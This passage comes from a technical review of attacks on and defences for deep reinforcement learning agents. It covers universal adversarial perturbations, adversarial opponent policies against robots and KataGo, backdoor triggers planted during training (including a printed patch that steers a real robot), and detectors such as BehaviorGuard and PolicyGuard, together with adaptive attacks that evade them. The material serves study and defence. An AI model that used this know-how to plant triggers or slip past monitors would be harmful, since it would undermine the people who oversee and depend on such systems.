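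A natural shift can move the sensitive spots again. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collected the gradient *g* of the loss *J* for every frame in a set *S* and found the single direction *G*_S that best fits them all. To compare two sets of frames, she used

$$\Lambda(S', S) = \frac{G_{S'}^{\top} \mathcal{L}(S)\, G_{S'}}{G_S^{\top} \mathcal{L}(S)\, G_S}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

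The quotient is 1 if the direction from *S*′ captures as much of the sensitivity in *S* as the best direction does, and 0 if it captures none. In Freeway, two sets of unaltered frames gave 0.99. Compression lowered this to 0.91 and rotation to 0.14. In Pong, two unaltered sets gave 0.49, and blur lowered this to 0.08. A list of sensitive pixels made before deployment may therefore be wrong once the camera has moved.

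Adversarially trained agents still had such directions, but they were concentrated in separate spots and in different places from those of ordinary agents. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the size of the gradient also varied more from frame to frame than for ordinary agents. An adversarially trained agent can therefore be stable in most frames and very unstable in a few.

### One perturbation for many frames and games

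The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every frame. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) tested whether a perturbation computed for a single frame would work throughout a game, or even in a different game.

A linear example shows why adding the same perturbation to every frame might work. Suppose the agent gives each action *a* the score *w*ₐ · *s*, where *w*ₐ is a list of weights, and takes the action with the highest score. If the attacker adds ε*w*_b to every frame, the score of action *b* rises by ε‖*w*_b‖², whatever the frame shows. Other actions gain less as long as their weights are not too similar to *w*_b, so with a large enough ε the agent takes action *b* on every frame. Random noise of the same length mostly cancels out, so for an Atari agent its typical effect is again about 168 times smaller.

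The next table gives the impact of a variant of Carlini and Wagner's attack that favours changing fewer pixels. An impact of 1 means the agent did as badly as one that always takes the worst action.

| Perturbation | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New for each frame | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| From one frame of the same game | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
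| From one frame of another game | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Random noise of the same size | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

In JamesBond, a fixed perturbation did much more harm than a new one for each frame. The fixed perturbation kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles, whereas the changing ones pushed it towards different actions and its mistakes had little effect. In CrazyClimber, the agent got stuck in a position that almost any other action would have freed it from. These attacks optimise the change of action in a single frame, so they can miss the sequence of mistakes that loses the most reward.

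Perturbations computed on ordinary agents also worked on agents defended with SA-DDQN. A perturbation computed on an ordinary CrazyClimber agent had an impact of 0.55 on the defended RoadRunner agent and 0.66 on the defended Pong agent, while noise had an impact of about 0.02 on each.

Korkmaz concludes that the games themselves share features that are useful in training but easy to manipulate. The evidence for this is incomplete. With the original form of Carlini and Wagner's attack, perturbations from another game had no more effect than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. In addition, all the agents were variants of DQN, so some of the transfer may come from their similar networks and learning algorithms.

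### Opponents that win by lying down

Editing every pixel of an agent's camera image requires breaking into the system, whereas other drivers or players can usually change what the agent sees only through their own actions. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether such actions are enough to attack a trained agent, using games between simulated robots. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. Earlier researchers had trained the victim robots by self-play, for at least 680 million steps against past versions of their opponents, which should make them robust to many ways of playing.

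Gleave and colleagues kept the victim's policy π_v fixed. To the attacker, the victim is then just part of the environment, with the transition probabilities

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_v)$$

where *a*_α is the attacker's action and *a*_v the victim's. The attacker can use standard reinforcement learning and needs no access to the victim's network. Here it trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training, with a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing.

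In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of the time, and the adversarial blocker won 86 per cent. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary in a penalty shoot-out also won without standing up.

In sumo wrestling, a player loses by falling, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games, fewer than normal opponents did.

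Gleave and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar behaviour alone could defeat the victims, using opponents that moved at random or not at all. These opponents won less than 1 per cent of games in sumo and against the runner. Unfamiliar behaviour was therefore not enough in those games, and the adversary's success depended on the particular posture it had learned. The result is less clear in the penalty shoot-out, where the control opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of games.

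The victims' internal activations looked unusual in both cases. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the victims' activations against normal opponents, then measured how probable other activations were under it. Activations against the adversary were the least probable, but those against random opponents were only slightly more probable. In sumo, even some normal opponents scored as low as random ones. A detector based on this measure would often raise false alarms.

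### What masking the opponent gains and costs

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary won by influencing what the victim, a runner, observed. They hid the adversary from the runner by replacing the inputs for the adversary's position with fixed values from a typical starting position. This is feature-level screening under ideal conditions, because the researchers knew exactly which inputs the adversary controlled.

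| Runner | Games won against the adversary | Games won against a normal blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 14% | 53% |
| Opponent masked | 99% | 22% |

Masking almost eliminated the attack, but the runner lost many more games to a normal blocker because it could no longer see where to dodge. If a fraction *q* of its opponents are adversaries, the runner wins 53 − 39*q* per cent of games when it can see its opponent and 22 + 77*q* per cent when it cannot. Masking therefore raises its win rate only if more than about 27 per cent (31/116) of opponents are adversaries.

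The 99 per cent figure holds only against an adversary that was trained against an unmasked runner and does not react to the mask. An attacker who knows about the mask can stop lying down and play like a normal blocker, which wins 78 per cent of the time against a masked runner. The runner can then expect to win at most 22 per cent of games, only slightly more than the 14 per cent it won without the mask.

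A perfectly rational player would never do better with less information, because it could ignore whatever did not help. The runner did better when it could not see the opponent's position, so the fault lay in how its policy used that feature. The opponent's position is relevant, so removing it removed useful information along with the weakness.

Gleave and colleagues also retrained the runner against the adversary. This cut the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent, but the runner lost its ability to play against normal blockers. Training against both kinds of opponent avoided most of this loss, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 per cent. New adversaries trained against the two retrained runners won at least as often as the first adversary had. These won differently, by lying on the ground so that the runner tripped over them. Retraining may have fixed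 the original confusion but left other weaknesses.

In the sumo game, the attack worked less well on four-legged robots than on humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an agent is more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of its inputs. The opponent controls 24 inputs in the humanoid version and 15 in the four-legged version. But four legs also make a robot harder to knock over, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

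### Attacks on Go programs

Go is a stronger test, because its best programs play far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes adversaries trained against one of them, KataGo. The adversaries won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although they played Go badly by ordinary standards. Their main strategy got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which they then surrounded. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

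Masking cannot work here, because a player has to see the other side's stones. In 2024, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first trained the program on hand-made positions of this type, the second alternated repeatedly between finding attacks and retraining, and the third replaced the usual network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, mostly with other versions of the ring attack.

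### Testing a defence with 2,328 attackers

Each of these defences looked better against old attackers than against new ones. Defences against false observations have the same problem, because researchers can only report how an agent did against the attackers they tried. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) examined how much the choice of attackers matters and proposed their own defence, Advis.

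Advis estimates the return under attack from ordinary episodes, so it needs no attacked episodes and no second network. It takes over Radial's worst-case policy π^wc, in which good actions are as unlikely as a perturbation could make them, and reweights the recorded episodes τ to match:

$$\hat J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho(\tau_i)\, R(\tau_i), \qquad \rho(\tau) = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

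Suppose one episode returned 10 through two good actions, each half as likely under attack, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If another episode returned 2 and has a weight of 1.75, the estimated return under attack is (0.25 × 10 + 1.75 × 2)/2 = 3, while the ordinary average is 6. Over long episodes, the weights can become extremely small or large. Twenty actions that are each half as likely give a weight of about one in a million. Advis therefore uses short stretches of an episode and gradually increases the assumed size of the attack during training.

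Andam and colleagues tested Advis and five earlier defences against three kinds of attacker, all of which must be trained. One learns to estimate the agent's future reward and looks for observations that lower it. Another learns to produce false observations directly. The third learns which action would hurt the agent most, then uses gradients to find an observation that makes the agent take that action. The researchers tried 776 combinations of training settings with three random seeds each, giving 2,328 attackers per agent. Earlier work typically used between 30 and 200.

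The settings that produced the strongest attackers differed from one defence to another. For the third kind of attacker, the top 5 per cent of 432 settings overlapped little across six defences. A new defence may therefore appear robust only because it was tested with attack settings that worked on an older defence but do not suit the new one.

Averages over attackers can also mislead. In one comparison of five agents, the agent with the best mean and median return failed almost completely under some attackers, while another agent had no such failures. The next table gives returns on three simulated bodies, first without attack and then under the strongest attack.

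| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

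WocaR-RL had the highest return without attack on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the lowest under attack on all three bodies. Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three but performed somewhat less well without attack. By the same calculation as for the masked runner, Advis is a better choice than the smoothness penalty only if the strongest attack occurs in more than about 28 per cent of episodes on HalfCheetah, 46 per cent on Walker2d and 68 per cent on Hopper.

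Earlier claims of robustness based on tests against a few attackers are therefore probably too optimistic, though these figures do not directly refute them. Andam and colleagues rewrote all the methods in their own software and tested each one separately, whereas earlier studies had often added a smoothness penalty to other defences. The table also includes no undefended agent, so it does not show how much each defence helped. Results varied widely between runs, especially on Walker2d.

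A programming error may also have affected some of the earlier defences. To find the worst false observation, the original program for the smoothness penalty starts from the true observation and follows the gradient of the change in behaviour. This gradient is zero at the start, because the change in behaviour is smallest when the observation is unchanged, so the program adds random noise to move the search away from that point. An error made the steps much too small early in training, and later projects copied the code. Agents trained with it may have faced weaker perturbations than their developers intended.

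Testing an agent against 2,328 attackers does not prove that it is safe, because a stronger attacker may exist. For one defence, the researchers also tried random searches with 7 to 56 settings. None found an attack as strong as the best from the full grid, though the larger searches came closer. Testing the six defences took about 8,292 processor-hours for each body, which few developers would spend on every new version of an agent.

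All these attackers also kept their changes to each reading within a fixed limit. When Andam and colleagues doubled that limit on Walker2d from 0.05 to 0.1, the lowest return of the Advis agent under the first kind of attacker fell from 3,190 to 910.

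## Experiments with hidden triggers planted during training

The attacks in the previous section exploited weaknesses that training had left by accident. In a backdoor attack, someone with access to the training deliberately creates a weakness and chooses the feature that triggers it. This is a risk for anyone who downloads a policy trained by someone else, because they see neither the training data nor the attacker's changes to it.

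### Two behaviours in one network

The attacker mixes altered experience into the training data, in which a trigger appears together with the behaviour the attacker wants. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, describe the result with two conditions:

$$\pi_b(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi_{\mathrm{clean}}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \pi_b(\cdot \mid f(x)) \approx \pi_{\mathrm{target}}(\cdot \mid f(x))$$

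Here *x* is an ordinary observation, *f*(*x*) is the same observation with the trigger added, and π_b is the poisoned policy. The network can learn both behaviours because the presence or absence of the trigger determines which one to use.

An ordinary test measures only the behaviour on the left. As with the two driving policies earlier, the average score cannot reflect a situation that never occurs in the test, however long the test runs. If an agent completes 10,000 episodes without failing, its failure rate under the test conditions is below about 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence (3/*n* for *n* episodes). But an attacker who shows the trigger in every episode may make the same agent fail every time.

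In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) tested a poisoned Pong agent. It won every point in clean games but only about half the points when a small patch appeared in some frames. They also poisoned simulated humanoid robots that race an opponent, hiding the trigger in the opponent's movements. The trigger never went off in ordinary play, and an opponent that moved at random found it in only 3 per cent of searches, each up to 1,000 episodes long.

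### Triggers in the image and in an opponent's moves

A trigger in the observation can be as small as a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the corner of the screen, but the attacker has to alter the image or put something in front of the camera to use it. If the trigger is in another agent's behaviour, the attacker only has to take part as that agent. In a simulated mobile network, Chen and colleagues hid the trigger in a series of signal measurements from one phone. When the phone sent them, the base station's controller disrupted another phone's connection.

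Yu and colleagues distinguish instant triggers, which take one step, from sequential triggers, which take several. Sequential triggers are harder to spot because each observation can look normal on its own. Opponents that win by lying down also affect the agent through their behaviour, but they exploit a weakness that nobody planted.

### An extreme spurious feature

A trigger is an extreme case of a spurious feature. In the daylight example, brightness usually accompanied traffic, and a developer could have told the two apart by recording some busy roads at night. In poisoned training data, the attacker's chosen behaviour follows the trigger every time, but the trigger never occurs in clean data, so a statistical test on clean data cannot detect the correlation.

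For the same reason, clean data cannot correct the policy. It only adds episodes in which the poisoned policy already behaves well. Langosco and colleagues corrected their agents with randomly placed coins, and the equivalent here would be episodes that contain the trigger and reward the right behaviour. A developer can make these only after finding the trigger.

Further training may still weaken a trigger by accident. Yu and colleagues retrained poisoned agents with PPO. In Breakout, this raised the score with the trigger present from 33 to 309, compared with 445 in a clean game. In Pong, it raised the score with the trigger present only from 2.1 to 3.0, compared with 16.9 in a clean game.

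### A printed patch in front of a real robot

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, trained a policy entirely in simulation, then tested whether a trigger planted during training still worked outside the simulator. The policy had to steer a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, to a goal in a room with fixed obstacles. It used a camera image and 36 distance readings from a laser scanner (LiDAR). The trigger was a small printed patch on the floor, which changed the image but not the distance readings.

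| Learning algorithm | Clean policy reaches goal | Poisoned policy reaches goal, no patch | Poisoned policy obeys the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.1% | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| TRPO | 93.4% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

The attacker could make the robot turn left or right, stop, or drive straight at an obstacle. Without the patch, poisoning lowered the PPO robot's success rate by only two percentage points. Someone with both the clean and the poisoned policy would need about 1,800 runs of each for this difference to reach twice its standard error, but a buyer has only the poisoned policy.

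The laser scanner still measured the distance to the obstacle while the robot drove into it. A second sensor therefore gives no protection by itself, because the network combines both inputs into one decision and the image may override the distances. Real conditions did weaken three earlier attacks developed in simulation, which worked in only 21 to 57 per cent of trials on the PPO robot. Huang, Ye and colleagues attribute this partly to the second sensor, whose readings vary from run to run and are outside the attacker's control.

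Using more poisoned data made the attack stronger but easier to notice. The patch worked in 89.4 per cent of trials, but the robot reached its goal in only 81.6 per cent of runs without the patch. The study covers one robot and one indoor task and tests no defence. It does not report the number of trials, so the margin of error is unknown.

### Cleaning the input

Input cleaning involves looking for the trigger, on the assumption that it differs from anything in clean observations. Provable Defense, a method from 2022, uses clean observations to define a "safe subspace" and projects each new observation onto it before it reaches the policy. Suppose an image has two pixels and the second is always black in clean data, so every clean image has the form (*x*, 0). If a trigger turns the second pixel white, the image becomes (*x*, 1), and the projection restores (*x*, 0).

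The projection requires no advance knowledge of the trigger and no change to the policy. But it would not remove a trigger made of ordinary things, such as a blue car in traffic, because clean images contain them too. For the same reason, it would not remove a trigger that consists of a series of legal moves by an opponent.

Published results for this method disagree. In the tests of Chen and colleagues, it raised the poisoned Pong agent's score from 0.03 to 0.97, where 1 means winning every point. In the Breakout tests of Yu and colleagues, it raised the score from 33 to 221 when the trigger was present, but lowered it from 445 to 212 in clean games. Chen and colleagues ended Pong after one point and Breakout after 550 steps, so small losses of detail had less time to add up. That may explain part of the gap, though the two groups may also have implemented the method differently. Cleaning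 also increased the time for 1,000 episodes from 14 minutes to 77. Neither group tested the method against an adaptive attack.

### Searching for the trigger by planning

Plan2Cleanse, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, tries to produce the trigger before the attacker does. It searches for the opponent's moves *a*₁ to *a*_T that cost the agent the most reward:

$$\max_{a_1, \dots, a_T}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R_t\right]$$

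The search uses a technique well known from game-playing programs, Monte Carlo tree search. It builds sequences move by move in a simulator and records how the agent responds. Some trials use random moves, and the rest use moves close to the most harmful ones found so far. The method requires a simulator and a reward that reflects the harm, but not clean data or access to the network's weights.

For the humanoid robots, 99.7 per cent of searches found a trigger, compared with 60.9 per cent for PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains a second agent to look for triggers. In the mobile network, the rate was 93.6 per cent for policies that nearly always responded to their trigger and 73.5 per cent for those that rarely did. The search found no triggers in clean policies.

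The search is efficient only if moves close to the trigger do some harm. If a trigger works like a password and has no effect until every move is correct, the reward gives no guidance and the search is little better than guessing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss rare triggers, and they report no adaptive attack.

Once the robot is in use, the method checks whether the opponent's current move is close to a known trigger. If so, it simulates several responses and picks the one with the highest expected reward. This raised the humanoid's win rate in the presence of the trigger from 34.7 to 53.3 per cent. A clean agent won only 47.0 per cent, so some of the gain probably comes from the planning and not from removing the backdoor. On four-legged robots, PolicyCleanse won 40.3 per cent, compared with 31.3 per cent for this method. Each replacement action for the humanoid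 took about 2,000 simulated steps.

In Atari games, the search instead covers one of 49 squares of the image at a time and records which square changes the agent's action. Across four patch designs, the correct square received between 70 and 94 per cent of the votes. But covering a square can reveal a patch only in frames that contain it, so this version works only after the attacker has shown the trigger.

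### Comparing behaviour with a clean record

BehaviorGuard ignores the input and watches the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions. Yu and colleagues first record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each action's probability in clean runs. At each later step, they measure how many standard deviations each of the *K* current probabilities *p* lies from its mean. The drift score *D* is half the sum of the squares of these distances:

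$$z_k = \frac{p_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad D = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_K^2}{2}$$

Suppose three actions have mean probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 give a drift score of 0.75, while 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 12.25. The method sets its threshold so that 5 per cent of clean steps exceed it. After five steps in a row above the threshold, it half the time replaces the policy's action with the most common action at the same step number in clean runs.

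With the trigger present, the method raised the Seaquest score from 141 to 1,656, close to the clean score of 1,663. In simulated sumo, where the trigger was a sequence of the opponent's moves, it raised the win rate from 15.9 to 36.6 per cent, compared with 33.0 per cent in clean games. The method needed only 19 minutes of preparation and added about 18 per cent to the running time.

In Breakout, the defended agent scored 518 with the trigger present, higher than the undefended agent's 445 in clean games. This may mean the test is too easy. The replacement action depends on the step number, not the screen, so it works best where every game unfolds in much the same way. On a road, the usual action at step 200 of earlier drives could steer a car into a wall. The drift score also does not account for the situation, so a justified emergency stop may look as suspicious as a triggered one.

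Yu and colleagues report that poisoned policies show some drift even without the trigger, so a buyer could detect the poisoning before using the policy. But this requires a baseline of clean runs from a policy the buyer already trusts, because a baseline recorded from the suspect policy would already include the drift. Yu and colleagues leave for future work how to set new baselines when conditions change and how to handle attackers who deliberately keep drift low.

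Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, judge each step by its observation and action together. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to 20,000 clean episodes. A step unlike anything in those episodes gets a high uncertainty. With a single clean example at distance *d*, a simplified version of the score is

$$U = 1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$$

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. The score is 0 for an identical step, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. Clean data is useful here even though it cannot reveal the trigger in advance, because it defines what is normal and so helps to recognise the triggered behaviour when it starts.

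The model was built to process whole episodes, but a step-level alarm must be raised before the episode ends. PolicyGuard therefore completes the current episode with endings from recorded episodes and averages the middle half of the resulting uncertainties. It needs only observations and actions, not the policy's weights or probabilities.

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on seven simulated games using AUROC, the probability that a random triggered step gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 for image patches and 0.859 for triggers in an opponent's moves. STRIP, a method from image classification that needs the action probabilities, reached 0.900 for patches. But when the attacker hid a separate failing policy behind a simple if-then rule, STRIP dropped to 0.482 while PolicyGuard reached 0.868.

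A detector with these averages can still raise many false alarms. Against a recent attack in Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75 per cent of triggered steps but flagged 10 per cent of clean ones. If 10 steps in 1,000 are triggered, it raises about 8 correct alarms and 100 false ones. PolicyGuard only raises alarms, so a developer has to decide what the agent should do next, and an agent that stopped at every alarm would be far too cautious.

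Guo and Huang also tried adaptive attacks. In two games between robots, the attacker chose harmful actions that looked normal to the detector. The agent did not learn to respond to the trigger with the usual amount of poisoned data. It did learn with more than twice as much, but it played worse in clean games and its uncertainty rose well above normal. In Breakout, the detector still achieved an AUROC of 0.837 against an image patch optimised to evade it. In both tests the defender used an updated model after the attack, which favours the defence. The theoretical argument gives no further assurance, because it assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the clean examples than normal steps do, which an adaptive attacker tries to prevent.

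### How the defences compare

| Defence | What it inspects | What it needs | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input cleaning | Each observation | Clean observations | None in these comparisons |
| Plan2Cleanse | Inputs that make the reward collapse | A simulator and an informative reward | None reported |
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities over several steps | Clean runs and action probabilities | Left to future work |
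| PolicyGuard | Each observation with its action | A clean environment | Tested in three games |

The main results use different measures (successful searches, recovered game scores and correctly ordered steps), so they cannot be used to rank these methods. Results for shared baselines are also inconsistent. SHINE, an earlier defence that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy, had the best Breakout score in Yu and colleagues' tests, but Chen and colleagues could not reproduce its published results, even after exchanging emails with its first author.

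A defence must also react in time. Guo and Huang observed that a poisoned agent usually loses an Atari game only after at least 7 harmful steps in a row, and a robot contest only after at least 10. BehaviorGuard's five-step wait is short enough for both, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a crash sooner.

### What planted triggers cannot establish about frequency

In all these experiments, the researchers poisoned the policies themselves and then showed them the trigger. The chance of harm from a downloaded policy is a product of three probabilities:

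$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{poisoned}) \times P(\text{trigger shown} \mid \text{poisoned}) \times P(\text{trigger works} \mid \text{shown})$$

The 83.5 per cent figure from the TurtleBot3 study is an estimate of the last factor for one robot. The experiments do not estimate the other two factors, which depend on who can tamper with training and what they would gain.

An audit could put an upper limit on the share of published policies that are poisoned. Plan2Cleanse found 73.5 per cent of triggers in the hardest mobile-network policies. If a method with that detection rate found no triggers in 300 published policies, we could be 95 per cent confident that at most about 1.4 per cent of such policies are poisoned. This limit would cover only triggers like those in the experiments, and a real attacker would have good reason to choose a different kind.

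## What tests of detectors show

BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard look for the effects of a planted trigger, but developers can use the same approach, a comparison with clean data, for any kind of unusual input without guessing in advance which feature will cause problems. An alarm does not change the policy, so its value depends on how often it is right and on what the agent does next.

### Distance from familiar features

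*A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures how far a new observation lies from those the policy already knows. It compares features, which are the activations of the network's last layer before the output. For each action *a*, the method takes clean observations on which the policy chose that action and fits a Gaussian distribution to their features, with mean μₐ and covariance Σₐ. An observation *s* with features *f*(*s*) gets its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest of these distributions as its score:

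$$M(s) = \min_a\,(f(s)-\mu_a)^{\top}\,\Sigma_a^{-1}\,(f(s)-\mu_a)$$

Because the distance uses the covariance, it can detect unusual combinations of features even when each value is ordinary by itself. Suppose that, for a single action, a driving policy has two features, brightness and traffic, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and with a correlation of 0.9. A bright, busy road at (1.5, 1.5) scores 2.4, while a bright, empty road at (1.5, −1.5) scores 45. If the features are Gaussian, 95 per cent of clean observations score below 5.99, so a threshold there would flag the empty road but not the busy one.

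The detector can catch the broken correlation only if the policy's features still include traffic. A policy that slows down for daylight may have stopped representing traffic, just as the agents in Suau and colleagues' study stopped using the signal's colour. Brightness alone then gives a score of 2.25, below the one-feature threshold of 3.84. The detector would miss the broken correlation because the features leave out traffic, which is also why the policy fails.

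Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) named the method MDX in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Like the 2021 version, it can use robust estimates of the mean and covariance, which a few bad training observations cannot distort much. A newer variant drops the Gaussian assumption and sets the threshold by conformal inference, which ranks scores from clean data that the detector has not yet seen. With 99 such scores, a threshold at the 95th smallest gives a false alarm for at most 5 per cent of new observations. This guarantee requires new observations to come from the same conditions as the 99, so it no longer holds after any shift, even a harmless one.

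Researchers report that detectors perform well on simple control tasks, Atari games and simulated driving. Early tests used random noise, simple adversarial perturbations and frames from a different game. A frame from a different game is easy to recognise, so a detector that catches one may still miss the change when a camera slips by a few degrees.

### Curvature at an attacked observation

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, look for traces of the optimiser that produced an attack. To find a nearby observation that makes a wrong action attractive, the attacker in their model minimises the loss *J* for that action plus a penalty *D* for distance from the true observation. At a minimum of *J* + *D*, the sum cannot curve downwards in any direction. If *D* curves upwards by at most *c*, then *J* can curve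 downwards by at most *c*. This limit does not apply to ordinary observations, because training adjusted only the network's weights.

Calculating the full curvature for an image would take too long at every step, so the method checks one direction. It takes the loss *J*(*s*) = −log π(*a*\* | *s*) for the agent's current favourite action *a*\*, which after a successful attack is the attacker's choice. It then moves the observation a short way along the sign of the gradient and compares the actual loss with a straight-line prediction:

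$$\mathcal{L}(s) = J(s+\eta) - J(s) - \nabla_s J(s)\cdot\eta, \qquad \eta = \epsilon\,\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J(s))}{\|\nabla_s J(s)\|_2}$$

Throughout the calculation, *a*\* remains the top-ranked action for the original observation. Suppose the loss is 0.10 and its slope predicts 0.15 after the step. At a clean frame, the loss might rise only to 0.12, a difference of −0.03 from the prediction. At an attacked frame, it might reach 0.16, a difference of +0.01. If the differences for clean frames average −0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the attacked frame is four standard deviations from the mean, and the detector flags it.

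In seven Atari games, with its threshold set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of clean frames, the detector caught at least 99.4 per cent of frames attacked with the sign method. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, it caught between 71.3 and 98.8 per cent, with an average of 86 per cent.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also ran adaptive attacks. One made the network's outputs on the attacked frame resemble those on an ordinary frame with a different action. This reduced the detection rate of an older image-classification method to below 2 per cent, but their own method still caught 86 to 99 per cent of the attacked frames. A stronger attack added $\mathcal{L}(s)$ to the quantity that Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises, in order to find inputs that were both harmful and hard to detect. Their method's detection rate then fell to between 38.1 per cent (Seaquest) and 84.9 per cent (RoadRunner),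 with an average of 63 per cent.

The researchers considered only versions of the second attack that kept at least 90 per cent of their effect on the agent. An attacker who accepts a weaker effect may escape detection more often. The theory also covers only perturbations optimised for the frame in which they appear. It therefore excludes Korkmaz's earlier perturbations, which were computed on one frame and then added to all the others, and changes of lighting, which are not optimised at all.

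### Two statistics over a window of time

A single observation may look normal when the sequence does not. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, therefore score the last ten readings of each sensor together. Their detector reduces these readings *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ to their mean and to a number *k* that measures how similar the latest reading is to the nine before it:

$$k = s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad d = \sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2$$

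Here *s* is a constant, set to 1.5, and σ controls how quickly the similarity falls as *d* grows. If all ten readings are equal, *d* is 0 and *k* is 1.5. If the last one jumps by 1 and σ² is 9, *d* is 9 and *k* falls to 0.55. The mean responds to a lasting offset in the readings, while *k* responds to a change in how they move.

For each sensor, the method trains an isolation forest on these pairs of numbers. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random, and a point that is alone after few splits counts as unusual. The anomaly score is the average over all sensors. Training took about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER, an earlier detector that calculates 794 statistics per window, and four minutes for PEDM, which learns to predict the next state.

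Aljaafari and colleagues tested detectors, including DEEDEE and PEDM, on a pole-balancing task and two simulated robot arms, and scored them by AUROC. On one arm, Reacher, DEEDEE scored 0.77 to 0.80 and PEDM 0.50 to 0.51 when each sensor error depended on the errors of the two previous steps. Under severe changes to the same arm's actions or severe outside forces, PEDM scored 0.95 to 0.99 and DEEDEE 0.65 to 0.72. They report that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with correlated sensor noise, but in their published scores PEDM led one of those tests by 0.87 to 0.82.

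The tests used random noise and altered physics, but no attacker who knew how the detector worked. Such an attacker could make changes the detector would miss, such as reordering the first nine readings of a window, which leaves the window's two statistics unchanged.

### When the correlation still holds

Of the two driving policies described earlier, A slows down for traffic and B slows down for daylight. As long as traffic and daylight occur together, both policies receive the same observations and take the same actions, so DEEDEE gives them the same scores. MDX and the curvature method also use information from inside the network, where A and B may differ. But a developer calibrates both methods on clean runs of the policy under test, so whatever happens inside B during those runs counts as normal. None of the three methods can reveal B's dependence on daylight until traffic or daylight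 occurs without the other.

Gajcin and Dusparic's *ReCCoVER* (2022) can do so in principle, because it breaks correlations on purpose before deployment. It first picks out critical states, in which the choice of action matters most. It then creates alternative environments in which it sets some feature *f* to a value *x* by intervention. In these it compares the agent's policy π with policies π_G that see only a subset *G* of the features. In simplified form, it reports a harmful dependence when

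$$\max_G\, J_{\mathrm{do}(f=x)}(\pi_G) > J_{\mathrm{do}(f=x)}(\pi)$$

where *J* is the expected return in the altered environment. Suppose the intervention makes a busy road dark. If the full policy earns 0.5 there and a policy that cannot see brightness earns 0.9, the full policy was relying on brightness, and the better subset tells the developer what to use in its place.

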